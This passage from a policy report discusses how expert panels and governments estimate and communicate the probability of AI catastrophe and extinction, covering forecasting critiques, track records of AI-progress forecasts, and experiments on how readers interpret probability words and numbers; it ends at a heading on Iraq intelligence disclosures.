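The answer format may also have pushed the numbers up. Someone with no idea what to expect, who spread 100 points evenly over five levels of harm, would give catastrophe 20 points, almost exactly the panel's average for its most worrying risks. The experts' averages differed from risk to risk, so they didn't all just spread their points evenly. But a question that lists "catastrophic" as one of five options tends to draw higher answers than one that asks only for the probability of catastrophe.

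Saeri and colleagues caution against adding the risks up. Their categories overlap, so an AI-designed bioweapon could count under both "weapons" and "dangerous capabilities", and one catastrophe would probably make others more likely. Treating 18 risks as independent, each with a 10 percent chance of ending in catastrophe, would put the chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030 at 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or about 85 percent. Such a misreading matters a great deal, because MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the study's website, notes that under most established risk frameworks even a 10 percent chance of catastrophe in five years would be "intolerable".

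The Australian figures need similar care. The Strategist compared loss of control to pandemics in both likelihood and consequence, using the British register as a benchmark. But the register gives the likelihood of a reasonable worst case, whereas the Australian experts estimated the likelihood of any event causing more than nine deaths and rated its severity separately. Good Ancestors, the charity behind the survey, reported in *Horizon 2* (2025), a submission to the Australian government, that 54 percent of the experts thought a harmful loss of control would be "catastrophic". This figure is a share of experts, not a probability, and "catastrophic" meant more than 1,000 deaths (a thousandth of the Delphi panel's threshold) or A$20 billion in costs. The charity was also campaigning for an Australian AI safety institute and an AI law, so it had an interest in the result.

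Even a carefully defined forecast can be resolved in a surprising way. The LEAP experts gave a 50 percent chance that the United States, Britain or the EU would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's most advanced models. The Forecasting Research Institute ruled that this didn't count because Anthropic had already released them, though most people would probably have said that it did.

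### The case against the numbers

The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that probabilities of human extinction from AI are little more than guesses. In their view, a government that restricts its citizens, for example by banning the open release of AI models, has to justify the policy to the people and companies harmed by it. They argue that a probability can't justify the policy unless someone can explain where the number came from. They consider three possible explanations and reject all of them.

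The first is induction from past cases, the method insurers use. Deciding which cases are similar takes judgement, but for car accidents that choice may change the estimate by only 20 percent or so. Geopolitical events are harder to classify, but they still have similar cases. When forecasters considered whether Greece would leave the euro, they could look at failed negotiations or at countries that had quit other international agreements. For extinction by AI, people have suggested comparisons with the extinction of animal species and the industrial revolution. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that neither provides evidence about whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it, which is most of what a forecaster needs to know.

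Scientists can deduce the risk of an asteroid catastrophe from theory. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and know how frequency falls as size increases, so they can extrapolate to impacts that nobody has seen. Scientists can then use data from nuclear tests and some physics to estimate how large an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin harvests worldwide. AI has no equivalent theory. Some researchers have estimated when human-level AI will arrive by assuming that it needs about as much computation as a brain, but that assumption is much shakier than the physics of asteroids, and it doesn't address loss of control.

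That leaves subjective judgement as the basis for estimates. In late 2022, AI experts and superforecasters spent months in a tournament trying to persuade one another about threats to humanity. The median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3 percent, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38 percent. A quarter of the experts gave 12 percent or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters gave figures too small to distinguish from zero on the organisers' chart. Few people changed their minds, despite cash incentives for persuading others. Narayanan and Kapoor read the participants' reasons and found speculation about the goals a superintelligent system might have, but hardly any quantitative models.

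Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a forecaster's good record on other questions cannot show whether that forecaster exaggerates rare risks. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, but one never gives an estimate below 1 percent and so would report a one-in-a-million risk as one in a hundred. The two differ only on the 1 percent of questions where the true chance is that low, and only slightly there, so luck on all the other questions hides the difference in their scores. They calculate that telling the two apart would take about a hundred million forecasts with a standard scoring rule, the logarithmic score, and about a trillion with another, the Brier score.

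These figures overstate the difficulty because they assume that the two forecasters answer different questions. If both answer the same ones, most of the luck cancels out when their scores are compared. A similar calculation for the logarithmic score then shows that about 100,000 questions are needed, of which only about 1,000 would concern events with a true chance below 1 percent. The cautious forecaster would expect ten of those 1,000 events to happen, and about five would. Given enough time, an organisation could collect a thousand such questions about rare cyberattacks or industrial accidents. It could not do so for extinction, and a forecaster who had proved accurate about accidents at chemical plants might still be very inaccurate about superintelligence.

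Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that existing estimates are too high. People who believe AI will transform the world are more likely to study it, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. The logarithmic score also gives forecasters an infinite penalty for assigning zero probability to something that then happens, but only a tiny one for assigning 1 percent to something that never does, so a forecaster unsure between the two has a reason to pick the higher number. These are plausible reasons for bias, though Narayanan and Kapoor cannot say how large it is. They deliberately leave aside reasons why estimates might be too low, because they think people who want to restrict others' freedom carry the burden of proof. That may be a fair rule for deciding whether to ban something, but a government that wants an accurate estimate needs to look for errors in both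 directions.

They don't want forecasters to stop publishing, but they ask that each forecast come with an explanation of the method and evidence behind it. They say policymakers should ignore surveys that merely add up researchers' opinions. They also support forecasts of AI's capabilities and economic effects, where forecasters can build a track record.

### The case for giving a number anyway

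Officials who refuse to state a probability still have to act as though they had one. A minister who spends nothing on preventing loss of control has treated the risk as small. Narayanan and Kapoor object to other people's forecasts, but they also predict that restricting AI development would probably make extinction more likely. That prediction is open to the same objections because it also concerns an event with no precedent. Governments face the same problem with nuclear war, where they must plan for escalation even though nuclear weapons have been used in only one war.

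Putting estimates in numbers also makes inconsistencies easier to spot. Suppose an official puts the chance of extinction from AI at one in a million, and the chance that an AI-enabled cyberattack will shut down a national power grid for a day at 1 percent. She says that if the attack happened, she would raise her estimate of extinction to one in a thousand. But then the grid scenario alone contributes 0.01 × 0.001, or one in 100,000, which is ten times her estimate of the total risk. This conflict would have been hard to notice if she had only called extinction "very unlikely" and the cyberattack "a concern".

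Changes in an estimate can be informative even when the estimate itself is doubtful. On Metaculus, a website that combines users' forecasts, the estimated chance of Russia invading Ukraine before 2023 rose from 34 percent in mid-December 2021 to 45 percent in late January and 70 percent on 11 February. Russia invaded on 24 February. Newspaper commentary over the same weeks ranged from "probably won't" to a definite no, which gave readers no clear sense of how the danger was changing.

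The example supports forecasts of misuse more than forecasts of extinction. Troops were massing at a border, states had invaded their neighbours many times before, and the question had an answer within months. Narayanan and Kapoor accept forecasting in such cases. An estimate of extinction risk might rise because of new evidence, or only because more people worried about extinction had joined the website, and nobody will be able to tell which from later events.

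Their opponents are at least right that an official estimate of extinction can organise an argument, by showing which assumptions matter and what would change the estimator's mind, even if nobody should rely on the figure. But the government would have to publish those assumptions, and a risk register that gives only a probability word leaves them out.

### Belief and plausibility

Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, accepts much of the criticism of these probabilities but still wants to quantify what experts know. Lohn, a senior fellow at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, separates uncertainty caused by randomness from uncertainty caused by ignorance. Probability handles randomness well, but he thinks the main problem with AI catastrophe is ignorance.

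He illustrates this with a die. You have seen three of its six faces, one with a star and two blank. The other three could have anything on them. How likely is a star on the next roll?

You know of only one face with a star, so the support for a star, which Lohn calls the belief, is 1/6, or 17 percent. You also know that two faces are blank, which leaves four that could have a star, so the plausibility of a star is 4/6, or 67 percent. The gap between the two, 50 percentage points, measures your ignorance about the three unseen faces. If you had to give a single probability, you might say 1/3, because one of the three faces you have seen has a star. That assumes the unseen faces are similar to the seen ones. If you instead thought each unseen face was equally likely to be starred or blank, you'd get 5/12, or 42 percent. Neither answer is wrong, but a listener who hears only a single number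 can't tell which assumption produced it.

For AI, Lohn would ask each expert how strong the evidence is for a catastrophe and how strong it is against one, and assign the rest to ignorance. An expert who says "25 percent" might mean that the evidence is complete and points to one chance in four, in which case belief and plausibility are both 25 percent. A second expert who gives the same figure might have very little evidence either way, with a belief of 0.1 percent and evidence against of 0.3 percent. The ratio is still one to three, so the probability is still 25 percent, but the plausibility (100 percent minus the evidence against) is 99.7 percent. Like an intelligence judgement made with low confidence, the second expert's estimate could rise or fall sharply with the next piece of research.

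Lohn applies this to a study in which a sceptical group put the chance of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 0.1 percent and a worried group put it at 25 percent. Mathematically, both groups could have had the same belief, 0.05 percent, and differed only in how much evidence they saw against a catastrophe. We don't know whether they did, because nobody asked them the extra questions. Their written reasons suggest that they also disagreed about the evidence for a catastrophe. The worried group was impressed that more intelligent species had driven less intelligent ones extinct, while the sceptics thought that sweeping changes usually happen slowly.

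When an analyst combines experts' estimates, the method's results vary widely with the assumptions. Suppose two experts give catastrophe 15 and 20 percent. If each is ignorant about the remainder, their combined belief is 1 − 0.85 × 0.80, or 32 percent, and the plausibility is 100 percent. If each sees the remainder as evidence against catastrophe, one standard formula (Dempster's rule) gives about 4 percent for both belief and plausibility. Another (Yager's rule) treats the experts' conflict as ignorance and gives a belief of 3 percent and a plausibility of 32 percent. All these calculations assume that the experts have independent evidence, but people who read the same AI papers mostly don't. For experts who share evidence, Lohn suggests a third formula that works more like an average.

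Lohn acknowledges that policymakers should doubt experts' ratings of the evidence as much as experts' probabilities, and that analysts have had more practice with probabilities. He also concedes that so much ignorance could produce alarmingly high plausibility figures. A headline with the phrase "99.7 percent plausible" for human extinction would be accurate in his terms but would mislead almost everyone.

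The two extra questions are more useful than the arithmetic. They resemble the confidence ratings that British and American analysts already give, but a rating of "low confidence" doesn't show whether the analyst has found signs of safety or has found nothing. An institute could describe the evidence on each side in a short paragraph without computing anything. That still wouldn't settle how much a government should spend on a risk when the evidence for and against it is weak.

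### What ten quiet years would show

Even if an institute published a clear probability of AI catastrophe, it would take a very long time to find out whether the figure was any good. Suppose one forecaster puts the yearly risk of an AI event that kills a million people at 2 percent, and another puts it at 10 percent. The first is five times as optimistic as the second, and governments would presumably want to know whom to believe. If the risk stays constant, the chance of ten years without such an event is:

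- 0.98¹⁰, or about 82 percent, if the first forecaster is right
- 0.90¹⁰, or about 35 percent, if the second is right

A quiet decade is therefore only about 2.3 times as likely under the lower estimate as under the higher one. Someone who initially trusted the two equally should be about 70 percent sure after such a decade that the lower estimate was closer to the truth. A defender of the higher estimate could reasonably reply that a quiet decade had a one-in-three chance of happening anyway. It would take about 35 quiet years to favour the lower estimate by 20 to 1. For estimates of 1 percent and 0.1 percent a year, which are closer to what the expert panels imply for the largest disasters, it would take about 330.

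A catastrophe in the first year would be more informative, favouring the pessimist's forecast by 5 to 1. But that evidence would come only after great harm, and if everyone died, nobody could use it to evaluate the forecasts.

In practice the evidence would be even weaker, because the risk would change from year to year. AI systems in the tenth year would differ greatly from those in the first, and ten safe years with weaker systems might be little evidence that stronger ones are safe. Better safeguards could also lower the risk. If a government waited for the record to settle the argument, the evidence it got would be about systems no longer in use.

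### The record on shorter questions

Forecasts of more frequent events are much easier to check, and some official forecasters have done well. In *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (2014), David Mandel and Alan Barnes scored 1,514 forecasts from Canadian intelligence reports. The analysts were good at separating what would happen from what wouldn't, and their probabilities were well calibrated. Their main fault was expressing more doubt than their record justified, especially on hard questions and on those that mattered most for policy. Government analysts can evidently produce useful probabilities, at least on political subjects with many precedents.

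The record on AI is more mixed. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compared survey forecasts with AI systems' actual scores at the end of that year. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, the median forecast was 40 percent and the result was 40.7 percent. On a test of simple computer tasks, forecasters expected 60 percent and the systems reached 72.6 percent. The largest miss was on Cybench, a test of hacking skills, where the median forecast was 20 percentage points too low. Hacking is the skill a government would most need to forecast if it wanted to predict AI-enabled cyberattacks.

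Longer-range forecasts have been less accurate. In October, Todd (2026) reviewed 18 months of predictions in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, while company leaders slightly overestimated it. Todd, who writes about AI and expected faster progress than most, had predicted that AI would score 32 percent on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, but it had scored 94 percent by September.

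The biggest error was in mathematics. In December 2024, more than 1,000 published AI researchers estimated when AI would solve a major open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. Their median answer was about 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026, although formal validation could take several years. By October, AI had also solved hundreds of other important open problems. Todd had put the chance of a Millennium Prize solution by the end of 2027 at 7 percent.

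Many of these misses share a cause, so they count for less than the same number of independent errors would. AI progress sped up in 2024, and forecasters weren't sure whether the faster trend would last. Todd says his early forecasts often fell between the old trend and the new one, so one wrong assumption made several of them wrong. He and most other forecasters correctly expected little effect on GDP and employment by now. Forecasters can therefore be wrong about what AI can do and still be right about how it affects the world, and the chance of a catastrophe depends on both.

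Superforecasters predict geopolitical events better than other people do, and Narayanan and Kapoor would trust them over AI experts if they had to choose. But in Todd's review, superforecasters did worse than the experts at predicting AI progress. Their low estimates of extinction may partly reflect an expectation that AI would advance slowly. The LEAP survey addresses this by asking for a separate forecast conditional on each pace of progress. Todd's scores are a reason to look closely at the forecasts for rapid progress.

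### Near-term misuse

For common kinds of misuse over a year or two, estimates are good enough to publish, provided that officials choose outcomes that can be measured, such as losses from cyber-enabled crime. Americans reported nearly $21 billion in such losses to the FBI in 2025, about twice as much as in 2022. The LEAP experts expect $25 billion in 2026 if AI progress is slow and $31 billion if it is rapid. By 2031, they expect $46 billion if progress is slow and $70 billion if it is rapid. The 2026 forecast can soon be checked, and if it proves badly wrong, the panel can adjust before making the next one. The National Cyber Security Centre's forecast of fully automated attacks could be tested in the same way if its analysts defined an "advanced" attack.

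An institute that published such forecasts should expect them to lag behind events, at least on hacking, and should revise them every few months. This weakness is manageable because readers who know that past forecasts erred in one direction can allow for it, and the institute can state its past errors next to the new figure.

Forecasters have more to go on for a biological attack that kills a million people than for a superintelligent machine, because the attack would involve human attackers, whose intentions and skills officials have studied for decades. But they have no comparable attacks to count, and skill at predicting fraud may not carry over. The Delphi panel's 21 percent doesn't help much, because its category includes malware, autonomous weapons and bioweapons, and financial losses alone could meet its threshold. Officials could publish an estimate for one well-defined attack, with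 a wide range and a plain statement that nobody has a record of predicting such events.

### Extinction

No existing method can establish whether the chance of extinction from AI this century is 10 percent, 0.1 percent or one in a million. Experts have no past cases to draw on and no agreed theory, their forecasts will never be scored for accuracy, and months of discussion among well-informed people barely narrowed their disagreement. A single official figure would hide these problems, because the state's authority would make it look more reliable than it is.

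The difference matters for policy. With about eight billion people alive, a 0.1 percent chance of extinction means 8 million expected deaths, enough to justify a great deal of spending on prevention. A one-in-a-million chance means 8,000. If officials could show that the risk was at least 0.1 percent, they wouldn't need to know whether it was as high as 10 percent, but nobody has shown that. Nobody has shown that the risk is below 0.1 percent either, so the unreliability of the estimates is no reason to treat it as zero.

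A government can reliably report the state of expert opinion. It could publish the full range of estimates with each group's definition and reasons, alongside the strongest evidence for and against. The document could include the LEAP medians for a catastrophe that kills more than 10 percent of humanity, labelled as the views of a particular panel in June 2026, but it should not give an official probability of extinction.

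## Do readers understand probability words and numbers?

An official estimate, or an official summary of expert opinion, is useful only if readers understand roughly what its authors meant. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018) describes a misunderstanding from 1961. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, who lead the American armed forces, privately gave a force of Cuban exiles about a 30 percent chance of toppling Fidel Castro, but their report to President Kennedy said only that the plan had "a fair chance of success". The general who drafted the report expected readers to take "fair" as "not too good". Kennedy thought it meant the odds were favourable, and he authorised the Bay of Pigs invasion.

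Researchers have since run many experiments on how people read such phrases. The texts were mostly about climate change and foreign affairs rather than AI, but officials now use largely the same phrases about AI.

### Words, tables and printed ranges

In the largest of these experiments, the psychologist David Budescu and colleagues tested the IPCC's likelihood terms on about 10,000 people in 24 countries. Participants read sentences from IPCC reports, such as one calling it "very likely" that heat waves will become more frequent, and estimated the probability the authors meant. Some could click through to the IPCC's table of definitions, while others saw the numerical definition printed next to each term. According to FERN's *Climate change report undercut by cloudy language*, a news report on the study, 27 percent of interpretations matched the IPCC's meaning without the printed numbers,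 and 40 percent matched with them.

Most participants took "very likely" to mean about 70 percent, according to Fordham University, where Budescu works. The IPCC uses the term to mean 90 percent or more. A reader who takes it to mean 70 percent when the IPCC means 90 thinks the chance that the event won't happen is 30 percent rather than 10. Printing the numbers doubled the rate of correct interpretations for the most extreme terms.

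The IPCC's overlapping bands may explain some of the confusion. *Verbal probabilities* (Wintle, Fraser and colleagues, 2019) reports a similar experiment with the American intelligence scale, whose bands don't overlap. The researchers showed each of 924 volunteers, about half of them Australian, eight sentences from US intelligence reports in one of four formats. For each sentence, the volunteers gave their lowest, highest and best estimates of the probability the writer meant.

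Wintle and colleagues then measured how far each person's range overlapped with the official one. Suppose a reader thinks "very unlikely" means 1 to 15 percent, when the official range is 5 to 20. The ranges share 10 percentage points (5 to 15) and together span 19 (1 to 20), so the overlap is 10/19, or 53 percent.

| Format | Average overlap with the official range | Best estimates inside the official range |
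|---|---|---|
| Words alone | 32% | 59% |
| Words with a link to the table | 39% | 64% |
| Words with the range in a pop-up | 40% | 65% |
| Words with the range printed beside them | 66% | 82% |

The link to the table did little because people rarely used it. Fewer than half of those who had the link clicked it, and those who did used it for an average of two of the eight sentences. In Budescu's international study, participants opened the table about one time in eight. Britain's Defence Intelligence also explained the yardstick on a separate page, so most readers of its Twitter posts about Ukraine probably never saw the explanation.

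Even with the range printed in the sentence, 18 percent of the best estimates fell outside it. Some readers may have missed the range or not believed it. Budescu and colleagues found that people's interpretations varied with their ideology and their beliefs about climate change, so a reader who thinks the danger is exaggerated may lower the stated figure. People with strong opinions about AI might do the same. Wintle and colleagues found no such link with political orientation, but they asked participants only how liberal or conservative they were, not what they thought about the subjects of the sentences.

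Probability words may be unnecessary when a report gives numbers. Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *Facilitating Sender-Receiver Agreement in Communicated Probabilities*, compared words, numbers and a combination of the two in an experiment with 1,202 people. Numbers alone and the combination both worked better than words alone, but the combination had no advantage over numbers alone. An institute that keeps the words therefore needs a reason other than clarity, such as consistency with the rest of government.

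As a compromise, Budescu (2016) proposed to the IPCC that authors keep the standard terms but have the option to print a narrower range than the official band when the evidence justified it, for example "likely (65–75%)". Readers would then learn which part of the band the authors meant.

### Why "unlikely" is harder to read than "likely"

Most statements about AI catastrophe would use words from the lower half of the probability scale, and people disagree more about what those words mean. In the experiment by Wintle and colleagues, the standard deviation of participants' best estimates, a measure of spread, was about 21 percentage points for "unlikely" and "very unlikely", compared with about 13 for "likely" and "very likely". One possible reason is that "likely" makes readers think of ways the event could happen, while "unlikely" makes them think of it not happening, without describing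 what would happen instead.

Readers also infer recommendations from probability words. Wintle and colleagues describe an earlier medical experiment in which almost three times as many people endorsed a treatment when told there was "some possibility" it would help as when told its success was "quite uncertain", although a separate group had assigned the two phrases the same probability. Collins and Mandel (2019), in *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers*, likewise found that words communicated an implied recommendation more clearly than they communicated a probability, while numbers did the reverse.

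An official who estimates a 25 percent chance that an AI system will escape its operators' control could defensibly warn that an escape is "unlikely" or that there is "some possibility" of one. "Unlikely" sounds like permission to worry about something else, while "some possibility" sounds like a reason to prepare. Anyone who chooses between them is also advising the reader, perhaps without meaning to.

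Most people will hear an official estimate second-hand, from a journalist, a colleague or a politician. Salmen, Dhami and Fiedler (2021) studied how official statements of uncertainty change as people retell them, and found that numbers were more likely than words to be repeated accurately and without bias. That fits the British press coverage in which "almost certainly" became "likely" and "likely" became "will". A journalist can still misquote "80 to 90 percent", but an editor can spot the mistake by checking the original.

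### Do numbers make readers overconfident?

Officials who object to numbers usually say that they make a rough judgement look like a measurement. If so, ministers who receive a percentage might trust it too much and act too quickly. *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser, 2017) tested this on 407 national security officials, most of them American military officers, and on members of the public.

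The officials read about proposed operations, such as a raid to rescue three aid workers held hostage in Syria. Some read that the hostages were "likely" to be in the building and that special forces were "very likely" to get them out alive if they were there. Others read the same text with "65 percent" and "80 percent" instead. All of them then rated their support for the raid and their support for waiting for more information, each on a seven-point scale.

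The numbers did not make officials more willing to act. In one group of 199, which judged only the hostage raid, average support for the raid was 4.5 with numbers and 5.3 with words, while support for waiting was 4.1 with numbers and 3.1 with words. A second group of 208 officials judged three different operations, and the format made no significant difference to their overall support. Members of the public, like the first group, were more cautious when they saw numbers.

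Friedman and colleagues could not tell whether the officials who saw numbers were thinking harder about the risks or simply disliked basing a decision on a percentage. The distinction matters for AI because, if numbers make people want to wait, they could delay precautions as well as rash decisions. In the experiment, the cautious choice was to hold back from a dangerous raid. For a minister deciding whether to pay for safeguards against loss of control, waiting for more information could be the riskier choice.

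### Do numbers make analysts overconfident?

The same researchers found more reason for concern about the people who make the estimates. In a second experiment, officials and members of the public judged how likely each of 35 statements was to be true. Most were about facts, such as whether Russia's economy had grown in 2014, and a few were forecasts. Half the participants answered in percentages and half chose from seven phrases.

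Officials who answered in percentages did 14 percent worse on the Brier score, mainly because they gave more extreme answers. The score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the truth (1 for true, 0 for false). An official who feels fairly sure may type "95 percent", while one picking from a list may choose "very likely", which covers a wider range of probabilities.

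The gap depends partly on how the researchers convert words into numbers for scoring. It fell to 8 percent when they used the ranges in Directive 203, the American intelligence standard. Among officials with better-than-median scores, the two formats performed about equally well. Percentages are therefore less risky for an institute that uses trained forecasters than for one that surveys ministry officials.

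Using words instead of numbers doesn't eliminate overconfidence either. A much larger study, Friedman's *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025), analysed 63,130 judgements by 1,894 officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners. Statements that these officials gave a 90 percent chance of being true were true only 57 percent of the time, while those they called "almost certain" were true 68 percent of the time.

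When officials said a statement had a "remote chance" of being true, it was true 12 percent of the time, while the British yardstick's upper limit for that phrase is about 5 percent. The officials were using an American list that doesn't define its phrases exactly, so this doesn't prove that they broke a rule. But it suggests that a "remote chance" in an official document may be higher than the yardstick implies, especially if the author has never had feedback on past judgements.

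Friedman also found that officials tended to overestimate the chance of whichever outcome he asked about. For example, he might ask half the officials for the chance that ISIS had killed more civilians than Boko Haram since 2010, and the other half for the chance that Boko Haram had killed more. The two average answers should add up to 100 percent, but across 280 questions they added up to 110. An institute that asks experts only for the chance that AI will cause a disaster should expect answers that are somewhat too high. It could check for this by asking a second group for the chance that AI won't cause one.

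These were quick answers to a survey, not finished intelligence assessments, and when Mandel and Barnes scored real forecasts by Canadian analysts, they found them too cautious rather than too confident. Overconfidence also seems possible to reduce. Officials who spent about two minutes reading about their predecessors' overconfidence had an average Brier score of 0.274, compared with 0.291 for those who didn't (lower is better). That is still worse than the 0.250 they would have scored by answering "50 percent" to every question.

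Analysts can get used to numbers, too. Between 2004 and 2011, Barnes had his Canadian intelligence unit add a score out of ten to the probability words in its reports, as in "very unlikely (1/10)". Wintle and colleagues report that his analysts resisted at first, partly because they feared the figures would look scientific, but got used to them and paid more attention to their own estimates.

### How much accuracy the words lose

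Even readers who understand every word on an official scale could still lose information, because the analyst has already rounded a number to a band. Friedman, Baker and colleagues measured this loss with data from the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament funded by a US intelligence research agency. They used 888,328 forecasts that 1,832 volunteers made on 380 questions about world politics between 2011 and 2015.

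The researchers replaced each volunteer's percentage forecast with the midpoint of the band it fell into and scored it again. A forecast of 60 percent, for example, became 67.5 percent, the midpoint of the American band for "likely" (55 to 80 percent). If the extra detail had been meaningless, this rounding would not have worsened the scores.

| Forecasts rounded to | Average increase in error, all forecasters | Average increase in error, superforecasters |
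|---|---|---|
| Directive 203's seven bands | 0.7% | 6.1% |
| Seven equal bands | 1.9% | 40.4% |
| Three equal bands | 11.8% | 236% |
| Two equal bands | 31.4% | 562% |

Rounding forecasts to the official American scale reduced most forecasters' accuracy very little. It reduced superforecasters' accuracy much more, although the percentage increase in their errors looks large partly because those errors were so small to begin with. On average, superforecasters could reliably distinguish about eleven levels of probability, more than any of the official scales provides. An institute that makes excellent forecasters write "unlikely" instead of a number therefore loses some of the useful precision in their forecasts.

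The two seven-band scales differ mainly at the ends. Directive 203 has narrow bands for the most extreme probabilities (1 to 5 percent and 95 to 99 percent), while each of the equal bands covers about 14 percentage points. With equal bands, a superforecaster's estimate of 1 percent is rounded to 7 percent. Rounding the superforecasters' estimates that fell in the lowest equal band increased their error by 86 percent on average. Friedman told the US Holocaust Memorial Museum that precise forecasts improved accuracy especially for very rare events.

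This evidence only partly supports giving precise estimates of AI catastrophe. The forecasts covered an average of 76 days, and the volunteers could learn from their results. Across all forecasters, rounding the forecasts in the lowest band slightly improved the score on the median question, which suggests that many people's very low estimates were too extreme. The study shows that some people can distinguish small probabilities over a few months, but it can't show that anyone can do so for events decades away.

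### The difference between 0.08 percent and 1 percent

Official scales can hide large differences between small probabilities. The LEAP panel's median expert put the chance of a catastrophe that kills more than 10 percent of humanity by 2030 at 0.08 percent if AI progress is slow and 1 percent if it is rapid. On the British yardstick, both are a "remote chance". A minister who read only those words would conclude that the speed of AI progress made no difference, although the experts thought rapid progress made the catastrophe more than twelve times as likely.

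| LEAP estimate | UK yardstick | US Directive 203 | IPCC scale | Risk register band |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.08% (by 2030, slow progress) | Remote chance | No term | Exceptionally unlikely | 1 |
| 1% (by 2030, rapid progress) | Remote chance | Remote | Exceptionally unlikely | Border of 2 and 3 |
| 5% (by 2050, rapid progress) | Remote chance | Remote or very unlikely | Very unlikely | Border of 3 and 4 |
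| 10% (by 2100, rapid progress) | Highly unlikely | Very unlikely | Very unlikely | 4 |

Only the bands in Britain's risk register clearly separate the two estimates for 2030. (Officials designed those bands for periods of two or five years, so for 2050 and 2100 the table shows only where the percentages would fall.)

A catastrophe of this size would kill at least 800 million people. The expected toll is 640,000 at the slow scenario's 0.08 percent and 8 million at the rapid scenario's 1 percent. A reader who knows the yardstick and takes "remote chance" to mean the middle of its band, about 2.5 percent, would get an expected toll of 20 million, which is 31 times too high for the slow scenario and 2.5 times too high for the rapid one. Readers who don't know the yardstick may go higher, since Wintle and colleagues found that people assigned higher probabilities to "almost no chance" than the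 American scale does.

The Brier score, the usual measure of accuracy, barely penalizes such mistakes. Suppose the true chance of an event is 0.08 percent and a forecaster says 1 percent. On average, the mistake adds (0.01 − 0.0008)², or about 0.00008, to her score. If the true chance is 60 percent and she says 50, it adds (0.6 − 0.5)², or 0.01, which is more than a hundred times as much. Friedman, Baker and colleagues found only a small average loss for the official American scale, but this is weak evidence that the scale suits catastrophes, where the ratio between two small probabilities can matter more than the difference between them.

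The register's bands work better because each boundary is five times the one before it: 0.2, 1, 5 and 25 percent. Officials could continue the pattern downwards. Five more bands would take the scale below one in a million, and 0.08 percent would fall in the first of them, between 0.04 and 0.2 percent. But officials would have to print numbers for the bands near zero, because it would be hard to find words for them all. People typically come up with only five or six probability terms when researchers ask for them, and few readers would know whether "extremely remote" meant more or less likely than "exceptionally unlikely".

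The same people gave both estimates, and their belief that rapid progress is much more dangerous is worth reporting even if the numbers themselves are wrong. A scale that gives both scenarios the same label hides that belief. Finer bands would show it, but they would not make the estimates more reliable.

### Trust when officials admit doubt

Officials sometimes worry that the public will trust them less if they admit how uncertain they are. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) tested this in five experiments. According to AI Impacts' *Paper Summary*, people who saw the uncertainty expressed in numbers became less confident in the figure, as they should, but did not lose trust in its source. *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues,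 2021), a follow-up with 10,519 people in several countries during the Covid-19 pandemic, described a growing body of research with similar findings.

The experiments by van der Bles and colleagues concerned uncertainty about facts and statistics. Admitting that a published figure might be slightly off is less awkward than admitting that experts disagree a hundredfold about the risk of extinction. Still, the results give officials little reason to hide an ordinary range. Van der Bles also told the Nuffield Foundation that people may feel misled if officials hide uncertainty and a figure stated with confidence turns out to be wrong.

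### Trust when the "unlikely" happens

A government that publishes many forecasts will see some unlikely events happen. If it correctly gives each of ten independent events a 30 percent chance, the chance that at least one occurs is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97 percent. Newspapers could then ridicule the forecast for that event even though the probability was correct.

The psychologists Jenkins, Harris and Lark found that when an event happens after forecasters gave it a low probability, they lose less credibility if they used a number instead of a word such as "unlikely". "Unlikely" sounds like a prediction that the event won't happen, whereas "30 percent" reminds people that it might. Collins and Mandel repeated the test in two experiments and got the same result. But when an event given a low probability didn't happen, forecasters who had used words were more credible. For events given a high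 probability, the format made no difference.

An institute that puts the chance of some AI disaster at 1 percent would therefore usually look slightly better if it used words, because the disaster usually wouldn't happen. If the disaster did happen, having used numbers would help the institute. That case is rare but probably deserves more weight, since the public would then need to believe what the institute said about the next danger. But a director who expects to stay in the job for three years has a reason to prefer words, because the disaster probably won't happen in that time.

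### Vague language as a way to persuade

Officials may also choose words over numbers to influence the reader. For *Numbers Tell, Words Sell*, Thaler, Toma and Wang (2024) ran two experiments in which some people had an incentive to push their audience's beliefs in one direction. In one, participants described the probabilities of abstract events to other people online. In the other, academic researchers described the sizes of effects in economics papers to government policymakers. In both, people used vague language strategically to persuade.

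Officials can follow a government's probability scale and still mislead readers. Suppose a British official thinks the chance of a serious AI-enabled attack is 56 percent and wants a bigger budget to prevent it. Writing "75 percent" would be a lie, but "likely" would be correct, because the yardstick uses it for about 55 to 75 percent. The readers tested by Wintle and colleagues took "likely" to mean about 73 percent on average. Similarly, an official who wants to calm investors can describe a 5 percent risk of disaster as "remote". Nobody could prove afterwards that either official had meant to mislead.

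Printing the standard range helps only a little here, because it includes both 56 and 75 percent. With the narrower ranges that Budescu proposed, an official would have to write something like "likely (55–60%)" and could no longer count on readers to imagine 73 percent.

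## What happened when governments disclosed intelligence estimates?

Participants in the experiments lost nothing by misreading a sentence, but some readers of real estimates were deciding whether to authorise a war, impose sanctions or leave their homes. Since 2002, American officials have disclosed judgements on Iraqi weapons, Iran's nuclear programme, Russia's plans for Ukraine and the origin of COVID-19. None of these concerned AI, but they show what politicians, journalists and foreign governments can do with official wording.

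### Iraq: a public version without the doubts

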